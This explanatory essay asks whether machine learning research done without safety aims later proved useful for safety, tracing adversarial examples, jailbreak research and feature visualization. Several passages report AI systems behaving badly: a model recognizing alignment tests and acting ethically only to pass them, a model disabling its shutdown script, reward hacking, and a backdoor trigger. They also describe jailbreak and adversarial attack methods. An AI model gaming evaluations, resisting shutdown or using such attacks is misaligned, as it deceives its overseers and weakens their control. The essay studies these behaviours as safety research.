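# AI research done without safety motivation that later proved safety-relevant

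## The claim and the evidence that could test it

AI safety researchers try to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Some of the methods they use to inspect and test those systems began elsewhere in machine learning, in work meant to explain how networks represent language, improve statistical estimates or train models faster. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace sparse autoencoders to work on sparse coding from the 1990s. Researchers now use these autoencoders to break a language model's internal state into interpretable pieces. The survey's history goes back to 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert worked out which functions simple networks could represent, for reasons unconnected with AI safety.

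Some researchers argue that because safety tools have come from research that did not aim to produce them, researchers should not always have to say in advance how their work will help safety. The historical claim can be checked, but it does not by itself justify the recommendation, since occasional lucky finds are compatible with almost any funding policy.

### Neural networks, alignment and interpretability

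A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple arithmetic. It takes in numbers, which may represent the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear rule and passes the results to the next layer. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations. After training, the parameters stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

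Training sets the parameters. Engineers define a training loss, a single number that is large when the network's outputs on its training examples are wrong and small when they are right. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The gradient is the list of slopes of that loss, one for each parameter: each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter went up slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step against its slope, then repeats. If θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the gradient and η for the step size, the update is

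θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

Suppose a network has a single parameter, w = 3, and multiplies its input by w, so an input of 2 gives an output of 6. If the correct answer is 10 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 16. The slope with respect to w is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, so raising w lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, w moves from 3 to 3.8, the output from 6 to 7.6 and the loss from 16 to 5.76. Training a large language model follows the same procedure with billions of parameters, using an algorithm called backpropagation to compute all the slopes in one pass back through the layers.

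Engineers therefore choose how a network learns but not what it learns, and nobody can tell what it has learned just by looking at its parameters. Two fields respond to this problem. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the publication Transformer, defines AI alignment as the effort to make AI act in accordance with human values. Interpretability is the effort to understand what models have learned and why they behave as they do. Its mechanistic branch studies the network's internal computations, usually by changing something inside the network and observing what happens to the output.

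*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, describes a case from the same year in which interpretability helped alignment. Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured a misalignment rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it, and the measured rate rose to roughly 8%. The correction was only partial, but without it the tests would have understated the misalignment rate. This is a single case, and Barez and colleagues caution that much of the interpretability literature relies on the largely untested assumption that understanding a model makes it safer.

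### The dispute over justifying research in advance

The DeepMind team told this story to explain a change of course. It had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It now recommended that researchers start from a "theory of change", an account of how a project could help advanced AI go well, and measure their progress on a proxy task, an objective test that stands in for the real goal. One commenter objected that this kind of reasoning steers people away from important science, because it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change beforehand for the most important breakthroughs. The commenter gave the example of Newton or Darwin having to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had the theory. Vaintrob, in *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*, similarly argues for building up understanding without first writing a plan for how,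 say, a study of creativity in image generators would lead to saving the world.

The team agrees that undirected exploration may produce the most important insights and that some fraction of the field should pursue it. But because curiosity-driven work is what many researchers enjoy most, the team expects the field to do more of it than its value warrants, and would rather the next researcher work on practical problems.

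The two sides also differ over timing. The DeepMind advice lets a researcher follow curiosity freely for a fixed period and choose a proxy task afterwards to fit whatever turned up. Internally, the team aims for a good signal within two weeks on whether a direction is working, and drops it if there is none. It advises against extending an exploration more than once without a proxy task. The dispute therefore depends partly on a factual question, which is how long useful findings took to prove useful. A finding that nobody could use for years would count against a two-week check, but one that solved some test problem almost at once would have passed, even if it was applied to safety much later.

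### Why alignment needs its own examples

Newton and Darwin are familiar witnesses for curiosity, and medicine has penicillin. There are several reasons to doubt that their testimony carries over.

Alignment may be a problem that only people working on it can solve. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), a post, counted neighboring academic work as a contribution to safety. One reader replied that research by people trying to do something else would probably not help much with the core problems. Another compared the matter to animal welfare. A huge academic field studies animals, and some of its findings are relevant to how farms treat them, yet nobody would say that animal welfare is therefore well looked after.

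Curiosity-driven AI research can also make AI more dangerous, whereas basic research on a disease does not usually make the disease worse. A participant in the DeepMind discussion agreed that open-ended curiosity drives important science, but asked whether it had also driven most of the AI progress that created the danger. The commenter who had invoked Newton answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, and that the recent scaling of deep learning put that effort on hold in favor of measurable scores. If so, curiosity does not drive much of what machine learning researchers do, and evidence about mainstream machine learning is only partly evidence about curiosity.

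In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo (2026) says that alignment researchers lost time translating their ideas into the concepts of mainstream machine learning and should have given those concepts less attention, although he credits mainstream researchers with pushing them to be more precise. If he is right, findings from outside alignment research may be framed in terms that miss what matters for safety.

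The time available also differs. Physicists had centuries to discover what mechanics was good for, whereas the DeepMind team bases its advice partly on the view that the most consequential AI systems may arrive soon. These differences don't refute the claim, but they mean it has to rest on cases from machine learning, where one can examine the finding, the people who made it and the safety question it eventually helped with.

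### Safety-motivated and undirected research

Safety-motivated research is work that researchers or funders chose in order to make AI systems safer or better aligned. Undirected research is work chosen for another reason, such as curiosity, statistics or performance, with no safety purpose at the time. "Undirected" refers only to safety, so a project to speed up training counts as undirected even though it has a definite goal.

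Both definitions are based on motive. Defining safety research by its usefulness would make the claim untestable, because any outside finding that helped would become safety research after the fact. Defining it by topic is difficult because the field's boundaries shift. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and the reduction of hazards in deployment. One of them later wrote, in a comment under the DeepMind post, that he had left out interpretability because he was skeptical of its mechanistic branch. Many other safety researchers would have treated interpretability as central.

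The LessWrong post *Unintentional AI safety research* uses its title phrase for research that contains safety-relevant information but wasn't conducted as safety research. The term is narrower than "undirected research", which also includes work that turned out to have no relevance to safety. Calculating a success rate requires counting both kinds.

The definitions also limit what the evidence can show. A safety team member who spends a month on a puzzle because it is interesting is still doing safety-motivated research, since the team's funders are paying for safety. The record of undirected research is therefore direct evidence on whether safety researchers should follow or fund work outside their field, but it applies only by analogy to how much freedom people inside the field should have.

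Findings can get different distances towards practical use, and four outcome levels mark how far.

- Phenomenon only: researchers have documented a behavior and have nothing further to show for it. Matters stood there in 1981, when Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko exploited a loophole in the rules of a role-playing game and won the US championship.
- Concept in use: the finding has given safety researchers an idea they reason with. "Specification gaming", meaning success by the letter of an objective and against its purpose, is one; the 2020 post mentions that Victoria Krakovna's list of cases had helped in talking to skeptical specialists.
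- Working method: a technique has done a safety-related job in an experiment. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from activations, became popular in studies of grammar and sentence structure. Barez and colleagues describe a later experiment in which probes predicted whether a hidden trigger in a language model was active, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.
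- Tool in regular safety use: developers apply the method to model after model. Interpretability audits are approaching this level at Anthropic, where Jack Lindsey's team worked on the audits of both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The claim is about tools, so a finding at either of the lowest two levels supports it only weakly. A concept can be very important to a field, but it is much harder to show that researchers needed the original paper to reach it.

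### What each kind of evidence can establish

A case history traces one finding from its original purpose to its use in safety. A well-documented case proves that research done for other reasons can become useful for safety. It can also show what people had to add along the way, but not how often this happens. Because researchers reinvent things, it can be hard to establish whether later work drew on an earlier paper. Transformer reports complaints from natural language processing researchers that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. If a method was invented twice, the earlier paper deserves less credit than its date suggests.

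Records of use are firmer evidence of which tools developers adopted. These appear in system cards, the reports developers publish on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. System cards do not show that the tools helped, or that something simpler would have done worse. In one test, for example, Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The DeepMind team began by reading the model's written reasoning and kept its techniques for examining the model's internals in reserve. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused by two conflicting instructions, and when the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took precedence, the model always complied. If the team had started with the internal techniques and found the same thing, those techniques would have been credited in a record of use with a result that did not require them.

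Counting papers can measure how much research of each kind there is, but only if the papers can be sorted. Sorting them is contentious. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir of twelve years of argument about AI risk, describes how hard it became to tell where safety research ended and capabilities research began. Changing the sorting rule can change the total by a large factor even if the research stays the same.

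Expert estimates can cover areas where nobody has collected counts, but they rest on judgment. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* scores whole fields out of ten for how much they help prevent catastrophe. Robustness to inputs unlike the training data gets 1, and agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, gets 3. The writer calls these scores "entirely subjective", and another informed person may score the fields quite differently.

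### Survivorship bias

Collecting more case histories will not correct their survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that passed some filter. People write the history of a finding once it has become useful, and nobody writes up the many findings that no safety researcher picked up.

Suppose six lines of undirected research each produced a safety tool. If ten lines were pursued in all, 60% produced one, and a funder choosing a line at random would more likely than not have got a tool. If 1,000 were pursued, 0.6% produced one, and the funder would have had to support about 167 to expect one tool. The six case histories would be the same either way, so they can't show how often undirected research produces safety tools.

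Suppose safety-motivated research yields one tool for every 20 lines of research (an invented figure). Undirected research would then yield tools at twelve times that rate in the first world and about one-eighth of that rate in the second. The advice on where to put scarce safety money would reverse, even though the stories are the same in both worlds.

A low rate can still produce many tools if the field is large enough. *Unintentional AI safety research* compares the 15,920 authors who submitted papers to one leading machine learning conference in 2019 with perhaps 400 people working full-time on catastrophic risk from AI, some of them on policy. These old, rough figures give a ratio of about forty to one. If an outside researcher were forty times less likely than a safety researcher to produce a safety tool, the two groups would still produce equal numbers. That would be a good reason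 to read the outside literature closely, but not to fund more of it from a safety budget.

The number of successes is uncertain as well. The same post's writer knew of no systematic effort to search technical research for findings relevant to safety, and thought that something important could be sitting unnoticed in the hundreds of thousands of papers already published. The six known successes might be out of a total of seven or sixty. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* raised the general question in 2020, "How often do scientists inadvertently solve a problem?", but left it for another post. Research that people expected to help safety, and that mostly did not, supplies some of the missing failures, but it leaves out research that nobody expected to help.

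## Adversarial examples and the study of how models fail

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, by optimization, to make a model get it wrong. In the best-known case, a network correctly labels a photograph as a panda, then labels it as a gibbon with high confidence after a change that people can hardly see. Resistance to such inputs is now a standard topic in AI safety, but the study of them has two separate origins. Some researchers found the effect in deep networks while trying to understand how those networks work. Others had already known about it for years in simpler models, through their work on stopping spam.

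### The discovery in deep networks

Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, found adversarial examples in 2011. In an interview on Scale AI's website, he recalled leaving them unpublished for more than a year, perhaps almost two, because he was "too lazy". He and his manager had planned a paper called "Blind Spots in Neural Networks". Then a colleague, Wojciech Zaremba, suggested a joint paper on various odd properties of networks. Several people dropped out because they thought their own contributions were too dull, so the paper that came out in December 2013 was mostly about adversarial examples.

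According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, Szegedy's group wanted to see which characteristics of an image a deep network had learned to rely on, so it searched for the smallest change that would make the network give a different answer. The group expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes it found were almost invisible.

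*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that deep networks can misclassify an image after changes too small to see, alongside a finding about whether single units or whole directions in a layer carry meaning. The researchers' reasons for studying these changes were scientific. Much of computer vision assumed that an image very close to a correctly classified one would get the same label, and deep networks violated this smoothness assumption. The failures were also puzzling because a network that does well on new photographs should not fail on copies that look identical to them. Finally, the researchers thought that the examples might improve training, and compared this to the existing computer vision practice of finding the cases a model gets wrong and training on those more heavily.

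Their method turns ordinary training around. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the parameters, whereas here the parameters stay fixed and the pixels move. Let x be an image with m pixel values between 0 and 1, f(x) the label the network gives it, l some wrong label and r the change. The problem is to

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m.

The goal was to find the valid image nearest to x that the network classifies as l. Solving this exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so the group minimized c|r| + loss(x + r, l). The first term keeps the change r small. The second is the usual loss, computed as though the wrong label l were correct, so reducing it moves the network's output towards l. The group then searched for a value of the weight c that gave a small change and still produced the label l.

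The search worked on every network and every image the group tried. On AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, the average change over 64 images was about 0.0065 per pixel value, and the network labeled a set of quite different pictures "ostrich" after they were altered. Random noise did far less damage. A network still got 51% right on handwritten digits with so much noise that people could hardly read them, but it got 0% right on digits with a much smaller optimized change.

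The researchers found it stranger that an example made for one network often fooled another. The table shows the percentage of images each classifier got wrong in some of their tests on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

| Images changed to fool | Linear classifier | Network with layers of 100 units | Network with layers of 200 units | Classifier built on an autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
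| Network with layers of 100 units | 28.9 | 100 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Network with layers of 200 units | 38.2 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Classifier built on an autoencoder | 23.4 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |
| Nothing (random noise, larger than any of these changes) | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Transfer was only partial at these sizes, and the linear classifier had an error rate of 6.7% even on unchanged images. But the group also trained two networks on separate halves of the data, made examples against one of them and enlarged the changes by roughly two-thirds. The other network misclassified 43% of these examples, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size. The effect can't be a quirk of one network, since the two networks shared no training images.

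Some evidence also supported the hope for better training. A small network trained on a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples reached a test error below 1.2% on ordinary digits. The same network got about 1.6% with weight decay, a standard way to limit overfitting, and about 1.3% with dropout, a newer method. The gain appeared only when the group also made adversarial changes to the outputs of the hidden layers. Judged on accuracy alone, this finding could have immediately passed the two-week check that the DeepMind team recommends for exploratory work, for a reason unconnected with safety.

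### Why small changes add up

In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples were rare points scattered densely among normal ones, like the rational numbers among the reals. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simpler explanation that needs only multiplication and addition.

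A linear unit multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, so its output is w·x. Changing the input by η changes the output by w·η. If no input value may move by more than ε, the most damaging change moves every value by exactly ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, this shifts the output by εmn.

A 224 × 224 color image has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. Suppose the weights average 0.01 in size and each value changes by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. If every change pushes the weighted sum in the same direction, the sum shifts by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007, or about 10.5. If the changes go up or down at random, most of them cancel, and the typical shift is √150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007, or about 0.03. No single pixel changes noticeably in either case,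 but the aligned change is nearly 400 times as strong, and the gap widens as images get larger.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his coauthors argued that engineers build them to behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. If so, a single slope calculation should be enough to find a damaging change:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ),

where J is the loss and the gradient is taken over the input x, not over the parameters. They named this the fast gradient sign method. On MNIST, with a larger ε of 0.25, it made one type of deep network misclassify 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

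The new method was fast enough to make adversarial training practical. It could produce fresh examples at every step of training, while the 2013 method needed a slow optimization for each one. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to minimize the average of the loss on normal digits and the loss on altered ones. Error on normal digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to about 0.78% with a larger network. The larger network misclassified 17.9% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network without adversarial training. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, as expected from the arithmetic above. Adversarial training did not fully solve the problem, because the network was still 81.4% confident on average when an adversarial digit fooled it.

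KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a post on common misconceptions, also gives better accuracy on normal inputs as the first reason to care about the subject. It mentions only afterward that a spammer might really try to fool a filter.

The linear account also explains part of the transfer between models, since networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights and so are vulnerable to changes in the same directions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this account by tracing exactly where a network switches from one linear rule to another. If the account were right, an image and its adversarial version should lie within the same linear region. The paper found them in different regions, and found that the network was more non-linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. It concluded that the account's linearity assumption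 was false. The attack is still useful, even though the explanation that led to it may be wrong.

### The older work on spam

Biggio and Roli date the beginning of the field to 2004, rather than 2013 or 2014. That year Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon after by Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, showed how a spammer could defeat a filter that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. The spammer misspells a few of the bad words that count most, or adds a few innocent ones, and the message stays readable. By 2010 security researchers were trying to counter this by spreading the weights more evenly, so that a spammer would have to change more words. Goodfellow and his coauthors described the same weakness of linear models ten years after the first spam papers.

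Some researchers hoped that non-linear classifiers would be safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their strongest attack on a non-linear detector of malicious PDF files succeeded on only 0.025% of the files. Biggio and Roli objected that the attack suited linear classifiers and so proved little. With colleagues, they built an attack that followed the classifier's gradient, and it defeated non-linear models, including neural networks. They also tried the method on MNIST digits and showed that an attack developed on a stand-in model could work against the real target. They presented this work at a conference in Prague in September 2013, three months before Szegedy's paper came out.

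Biggio and Roli have an interest in claiming priority, but they describe the two discoveries as parallel and independent, and the publication dates are easy to check. Those dates weaken the case for curiosity-driven research. If Szegedy had never published his examples, security researchers with a practical purpose would still have given the field gradient attacks on neural networks. Szegedy made the discovery two years earlier out of curiosity, but only the security researchers had a reason to publish promptly.

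The 2013 paper clearly brought the problem more attention. It showed that changes nobody could see caused the failure even in the largest and most admired image networks of the day, and Biggio and Roli credit it with raising enormous interest. By their count, more than 150 papers on the subject appeared on a single preprint server within two years.

Whether the security work counts as undirected depends on how broadly one defines "safety". Researchers defending spam filters in 2004 weren't worried about AI systems causing catastrophes, so under a narrow definition, both lines of work came from outside AI safety. But the spam researchers knew who their adversary was and what success would mean, which makes their work a poor example of what people can achieve without a theory of change.

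The different motives also led to different methods. Szegedy's group wanted to know how sensitive a network is, so it looked for the smallest change to an input that causes an error. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should always be minimal. A real attacker will change the input as much as they can get away with, so a security test should find the most damaging attack within a given limit, then gradually raise the limit and plot how accuracy falls. A classifier that is more accurate on normal data may turn out to be less accurate as the limit rises. Researchers who came to the subject through the 2013 paper had to learn this separately.

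### How the subject entered AI safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) set out five research problems about accidents, meaning harm that nobody intended. Adversarial examples come up under one of these, reward hacking, which is much the same thing as specification gaming: a cleaning robot scored on how little mess it sees might close its eyes. Designers often cannot write down the score they want, so they train a second neural network to judge the system's behavior. That network may be vulnerable to adversarial examples. If it gives an absurdly high score to some strange behavior, a system optimizing the score may find it.

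In the paper, the adversary is therefore the learning process, not a person as in the spam story. The process searches for high scores as Szegedy's optimization searched for wrong labels. The suggested remedies include the adversarial training of Goodfellow and his coauthors. The paper calls adversarial examples only one form of reward hacking, so resistance to them could solve only part of the problem. It lists attacks by malicious people under security, as a related topic.

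OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which Goodfellow co-wrote after moving there, said more directly that adversarial examples were a concrete safety problem that researchers could work on in the short term. It argued that people usually associate AI safety with systems far more intelligent than humans, but adversarial examples showed that simple, existing algorithms were already doing things their designers did not intend. It cited experiments on game-playing agents, in which changes too subtle for a person to see made an agent move its paddle down in Pong when it should have moved up. The survey *AI safety* (2020) listed adversarial robustness as one of the field's areas, and a year later Hendrycks and colleagues made robustness one of their four areas.

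With language models, the harmful outcome changed from a wrong label to a forbidden answer. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find such failures before others do, and in automated red-teaming a program searches for the attacks. The developer can then train the model on the attacks that succeed, which is adversarial training applied to language models.

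### A decade of broken defenses

OpenAI's 2017 article reported that every defense its researchers had tried failed against an attacker who knew about it. One of those defenses, defensive distillation, came from research with no safety aim. Engineers had invented distillation to compress a large network into a smaller one that imitates it, and security researchers reused it to make a model's outputs change more smoothly in the directions an attacker would exploit.

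Defenses of this kind often failed because they hid the weakness without removing it. Suppose a classifier outputs "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". An attacker can make small changes to the picture and keep those that raise the cat figure. If the owner makes the classifier output only "airplane", the attacker can no longer see the effect of small changes, but every picture that fooled the classifier before still fools it. The attacker can train a substitute model that does give percentages, make adversarial examples for it, and use them on the original, since such examples often transfer between models. OpenAI found that adversarial training and defensive distillation both unintentionally hid weaknesses in this way to some extent.

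According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025), later evaluations showed that most of the new heuristic defenses were flawed, often by using attacks that already existed when the defense came out. The researchers who developed these defenses had not tested them hard enough, which Schwinn and his coauthors blame on a culture that rewarded better benchmark numbers over careful testing.

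Researchers developed certified robustness to escape this cycle by proof. Failing to find a successful attack doesn't prove that a model is robust. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a given size can alter the model's answer. If attacks fool a classifier on 30 of 100 images, and certificates cover 50 of the others, then between 30 and 50 of the images are vulnerable.

In their 2013 paper, Szegedy and colleagues described an early way to guarantee that a network has no adversarial examples. They calculated an upper limit on how much each layer could magnify a change in its input. The product of these limits bounds the whole network, and a small enough bound would provide the guarantee. For AlexNet, the limits on the eight main layers ran from 2.75 to 11. Their product is about 790,000, which is too large to guarantee anything in practice, although they noted that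 a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist. Later methods gave much tighter bounds, but Schwinn and colleagues report that most of them did not scale to large datasets or needed much more computation, and that a wide gap remains between what certificates guarantee and what attacks achieve.

The harshest judgment comes from people who work in the field. In *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic and ETH Zurich state in the subtitle that adversarial research on language models "Is Not Making Any Progress". They start with the easier problem of images, where researchers agreed that an attacker could change each pixel value by at most, say, 8/255, and that success meant a wrong label. After ten years of work, even that problem is largely unsolved.

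Neither convention applies to language models. Nothing naturally limits what an attacker may type, and "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, and that model makes mistakes and can itself be attacked. Text also consists of separate words, which can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so gradients are much less useful for finding attacks. Both position papers cite 2024 experiments by Li and colleagues in which people found better attacks than automated methods did, whereas automated methods had long been better against image classifiers.

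Rando and colleagues consider the objection that preventing jailbreaks might be easier than classifying images, because a model only has to avoid giving certain answers, whereas a classifier must still label ordinary images correctly. They answer that a person can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions. Other researchers point out that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but say that resistance to the strongest attacks has barely improved and that most models still produce harmful output under attack.

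Their subtitle therefore overstates their argument. They concede that there may have been progress against ordinary misuse, which matters a lot to a company with millions of users. And if nobody can measure robustness reliably, as they say, then showing that the field has made no progress is about as hard as showing that it has. Their case is much stronger for images, where the goal was clear and the tests were repeatable, but the defenses still failed.

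### What carried over

The practice of stating a threat model has lasted better than any particular defense. A threat model sets out what the attacker wants, how much they know about the system and what they can change. The practice developed independently of the 2013 paper. Biggio and Roli built their threat model on a classification of attacks that Marco Barreno and colleagues had begun in 2006. Rando and his coauthors use the same terms to explain that language models are hard to defend because an attacker with a copy of the model can now retrain it as well as choose its inputs.

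The rules for evaluating defenses came out of the long series of failures. Researchers learned to assume that the attacker knows everything about the system, including its defense, and to design a new attack for each defense. They also learned to check their own tests. An attack with a larger budget should never succeed less often, and an attack with no limits should always succeed, because it could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. If the unlimited attack fails, the test is faulty. Schwinn and his coauthors warn that this last check does not carry over directly to language models. Even an unlimited automated attack on a language model often fails without a lot of human effort, so a model that survives one may only have faced a weak attack.

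Adversarial training is the one technique from the early image work that is now used to defend language models. Rando and his coauthors list it among current defenses but caution that it mostly covers known attacks, so it gives no assurance against new ones. In terms of outcome levels, it is a working method with a known limit. The concept of adversarial examples is the more secure result, and safety researchers use it constantly.

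How much the unsolved part matters depends on where a model is used. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that a model can be safe without strong robustness if successful attacks are unlikely where it operates, and that keeping attackers away may work as well as making the model impossible to fool. That is a reasonable answer for a classifier inside a locked factory, but it helps less with a chatbot open to the public. It doesn't help at all with the case that brought adversarial examples into AI safety in 2016, in which the system being trained searches for blind spots in the network that scores it and must have access to that network.

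## Feature visualization and the first circuits

Adversarial examples came from changing an image's pixels until a network misclassified it. The same calculation can help explain a network. Researchers pick one unit, which is one of the numbers a layer computes, and change the pixels to make its activation as high as they can. The resulting picture gives an idea of what the unit detects. This technique, feature visualization, dates from 2009, more than four years before Szegedy's paper.

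### Making a picture of what a unit detects

A unit in a network's first layer multiplies the pixels directly by its weights, so one can display the weights as an image. They often look like pen strokes or small edges. Units in deeper layers take their input from other units, so their weights are hard to interpret by eye. One could collect the training images that activate such a unit most, but it would still be unclear how many to collect, what they had in common and which part of each one mattered.

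Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed searching through all possible images instead. If h(x) is the unit's activation for the image x, the problem is to find

x* = arg max h(x) subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

Here ‖x‖ is the size of the image (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) and ρ is a fixed number. Without this limit, the search could often raise the activation just by making the pixel values larger. Suppose a first-layer unit takes input from two pixels, with weights 3 and 4, and ρ is 1. The image (1, 0) gives an activation of 3, while (0.6, 0.8) gives 5, the highest possible value. The best image is the weights themselves, scaled down to size 1. Deeper units have no such shortcut, so the search goes step by step:

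1. Train the network, then freeze its parameters.
2. Fill an image with random pixel values.
3. Run the image through the network and use backpropagation to find the slope of the unit's activation with respect to each pixel.
4. Move every pixel a small step up its slope: x ← x + η∇ₓh(x).
5. Scale the image back to size ρ and repeat until the activation stops rising.

Erhan and his coauthors tried this on networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. They started from nine random images for each unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same picture. Some third-layer units in the digit networks produced shapes like digits, and some deeper units in the patch networks responded to corners. A picture made for one unit mostly activated that unit and not its neighbors.

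The method failed on patches of 20 × 20 pixels, where different starting points no longer led to the same picture. The group suspected that the method had worked only because the earlier images were so simple.

They wanted to help researchers understand how and why deep networks work, and they compared this to studying single neurons in the brain. They had no objective way to compare their technique, which they called activation maximization, with two other ways of picturing a unit, so they judged by eye. The project would have been hard to defend under the DeepMind team's advice to find an objective proxy task quickly.

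### Classification, architecture and art

In 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues used the technique to picture classes that a network had learned from unlabeled images. Other researchers then applied it to convolutional networks, which use the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in an image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Instead of a hidden unit, they maximized S(I), the score that the network gives an image I for one class, minus a penalty on large pixel values:

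S(I) − λ‖I‖².

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search maximized the raw score for a class rather than its probability because a network turns its scores into probabilities that add up to one, so the search could raise the probability of "dog" just by lowering the scores of all the other classes. Maximizing the probability produced less clear pictures.

Simonyan's group wanted to understand what the network had learned about each class, but they also had a practical use in mind. For a given photograph, the slope of the class score at each pixel shows where a small change would affect the score most. The group used maps of these slopes, now called saliency maps, to locate objects in a 2013 competition. Their method failed on 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but they had trained their network without any information about where the objects were.

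Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know why these networks did so well and how to improve them. They thought that without understanding them, building better models came down to trial and error. Their method used a real photograph rather than searching for an image. They ran the photograph through the network, set every activation in a layer except one to zero, and passed the remaining activation backwards through the layers to see which part of the photograph had caused it.

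Looking at AlexNet this way, they found that its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. The second layer also contained artifacts, because the first-layer filters moved across the image four pixels at a time. They shrank the filters from 11 × 11 pixels to 7 × 7 and halved the step to two pixels. After these changes, the correct label was missing from the network's top five guesses for 16.5% of validation images, down from 18.2%. The first measurable benefit of these pictures was therefore a more accurate image classifier, which did not in itself improve safety.

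Alexander Mordvintsev, a Google engineer in Zurich, studied the insides of neural networks out of curiosity. According to Miller, in *DeepDream*, he worked on SafeSearch, which keeps spam and pornography out of search results, and this research was not part of his official duties. Google let its engineers spend up to a fifth of their time on other projects related to the company. When a noise woke him shortly after midnight on May 18, 2015, he had an idea and started to write the code. He posted some of the resulting pictures on an internal website before going back to bed, and colleagues in California, where it was still afternoon, passed them around.

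His program, DeepDream, starts from a photograph and amplifies whatever a chosen layer already detects in it. It can do this by maximizing the sum of the squared activations in the layer. The slope of a² is 2a, so the most active units are amplified the most. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the program makes it look more like a bird, which activates the bird units more strongly on the next pass. In one picture, a cat gained extra eyes on its haunches and the features of a dog. The dog features appeared because the network's training images covered 118 breeds of dog.

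In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) gave several purposes for the technique: understanding how networks classify images, improving their design, checking what they have learned and perhaps giving artists a new tool. When they released their code two weeks later, in *DeepDream* (2015), they wrote that the process had "also generated some beautiful art".

One of their examples comes close to a safety test. They generated pictures of what a network had learned to classify as a dumbbell, and every dumbbell had a muscular arm attached. The network might never have been trained on a dumbbell without one. An ordinary test might not have revealed the mistake, because the network could have been highly accurate on photographs like those it was trained on.

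### Keeping the image natural

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) showed that when the only constraint is a limit on the size of the pixel values, searching a large network produces an image full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns that still activates the unit strongly. They traced part of the problem to layers that skip positions or pool neighboring values, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradients. They also thought these images were closely related to adversarial examples, which Szegedy's group had searched for on purpose.

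Most of the progress between 2009 and 2017 came from better penalties and constraints. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several new ones because earlier pictures had been hard to recognize. Olah and his coauthors sorted the approaches into three families.

The most direct way to reduce the noise is to penalize fine detail, for example by adding up the differences between neighboring pixels. A row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 contains five jumps of size 1, and a row with the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 contains only one. If the penalty is 0.5 per jump, the stripes lose 2.5 and the single edge loses 0.5. The stripes then score higher only if the unit's activation is more than 2 higher for them than for the edge. The penalty also applies to real edges, so it discourages them along with the noise.

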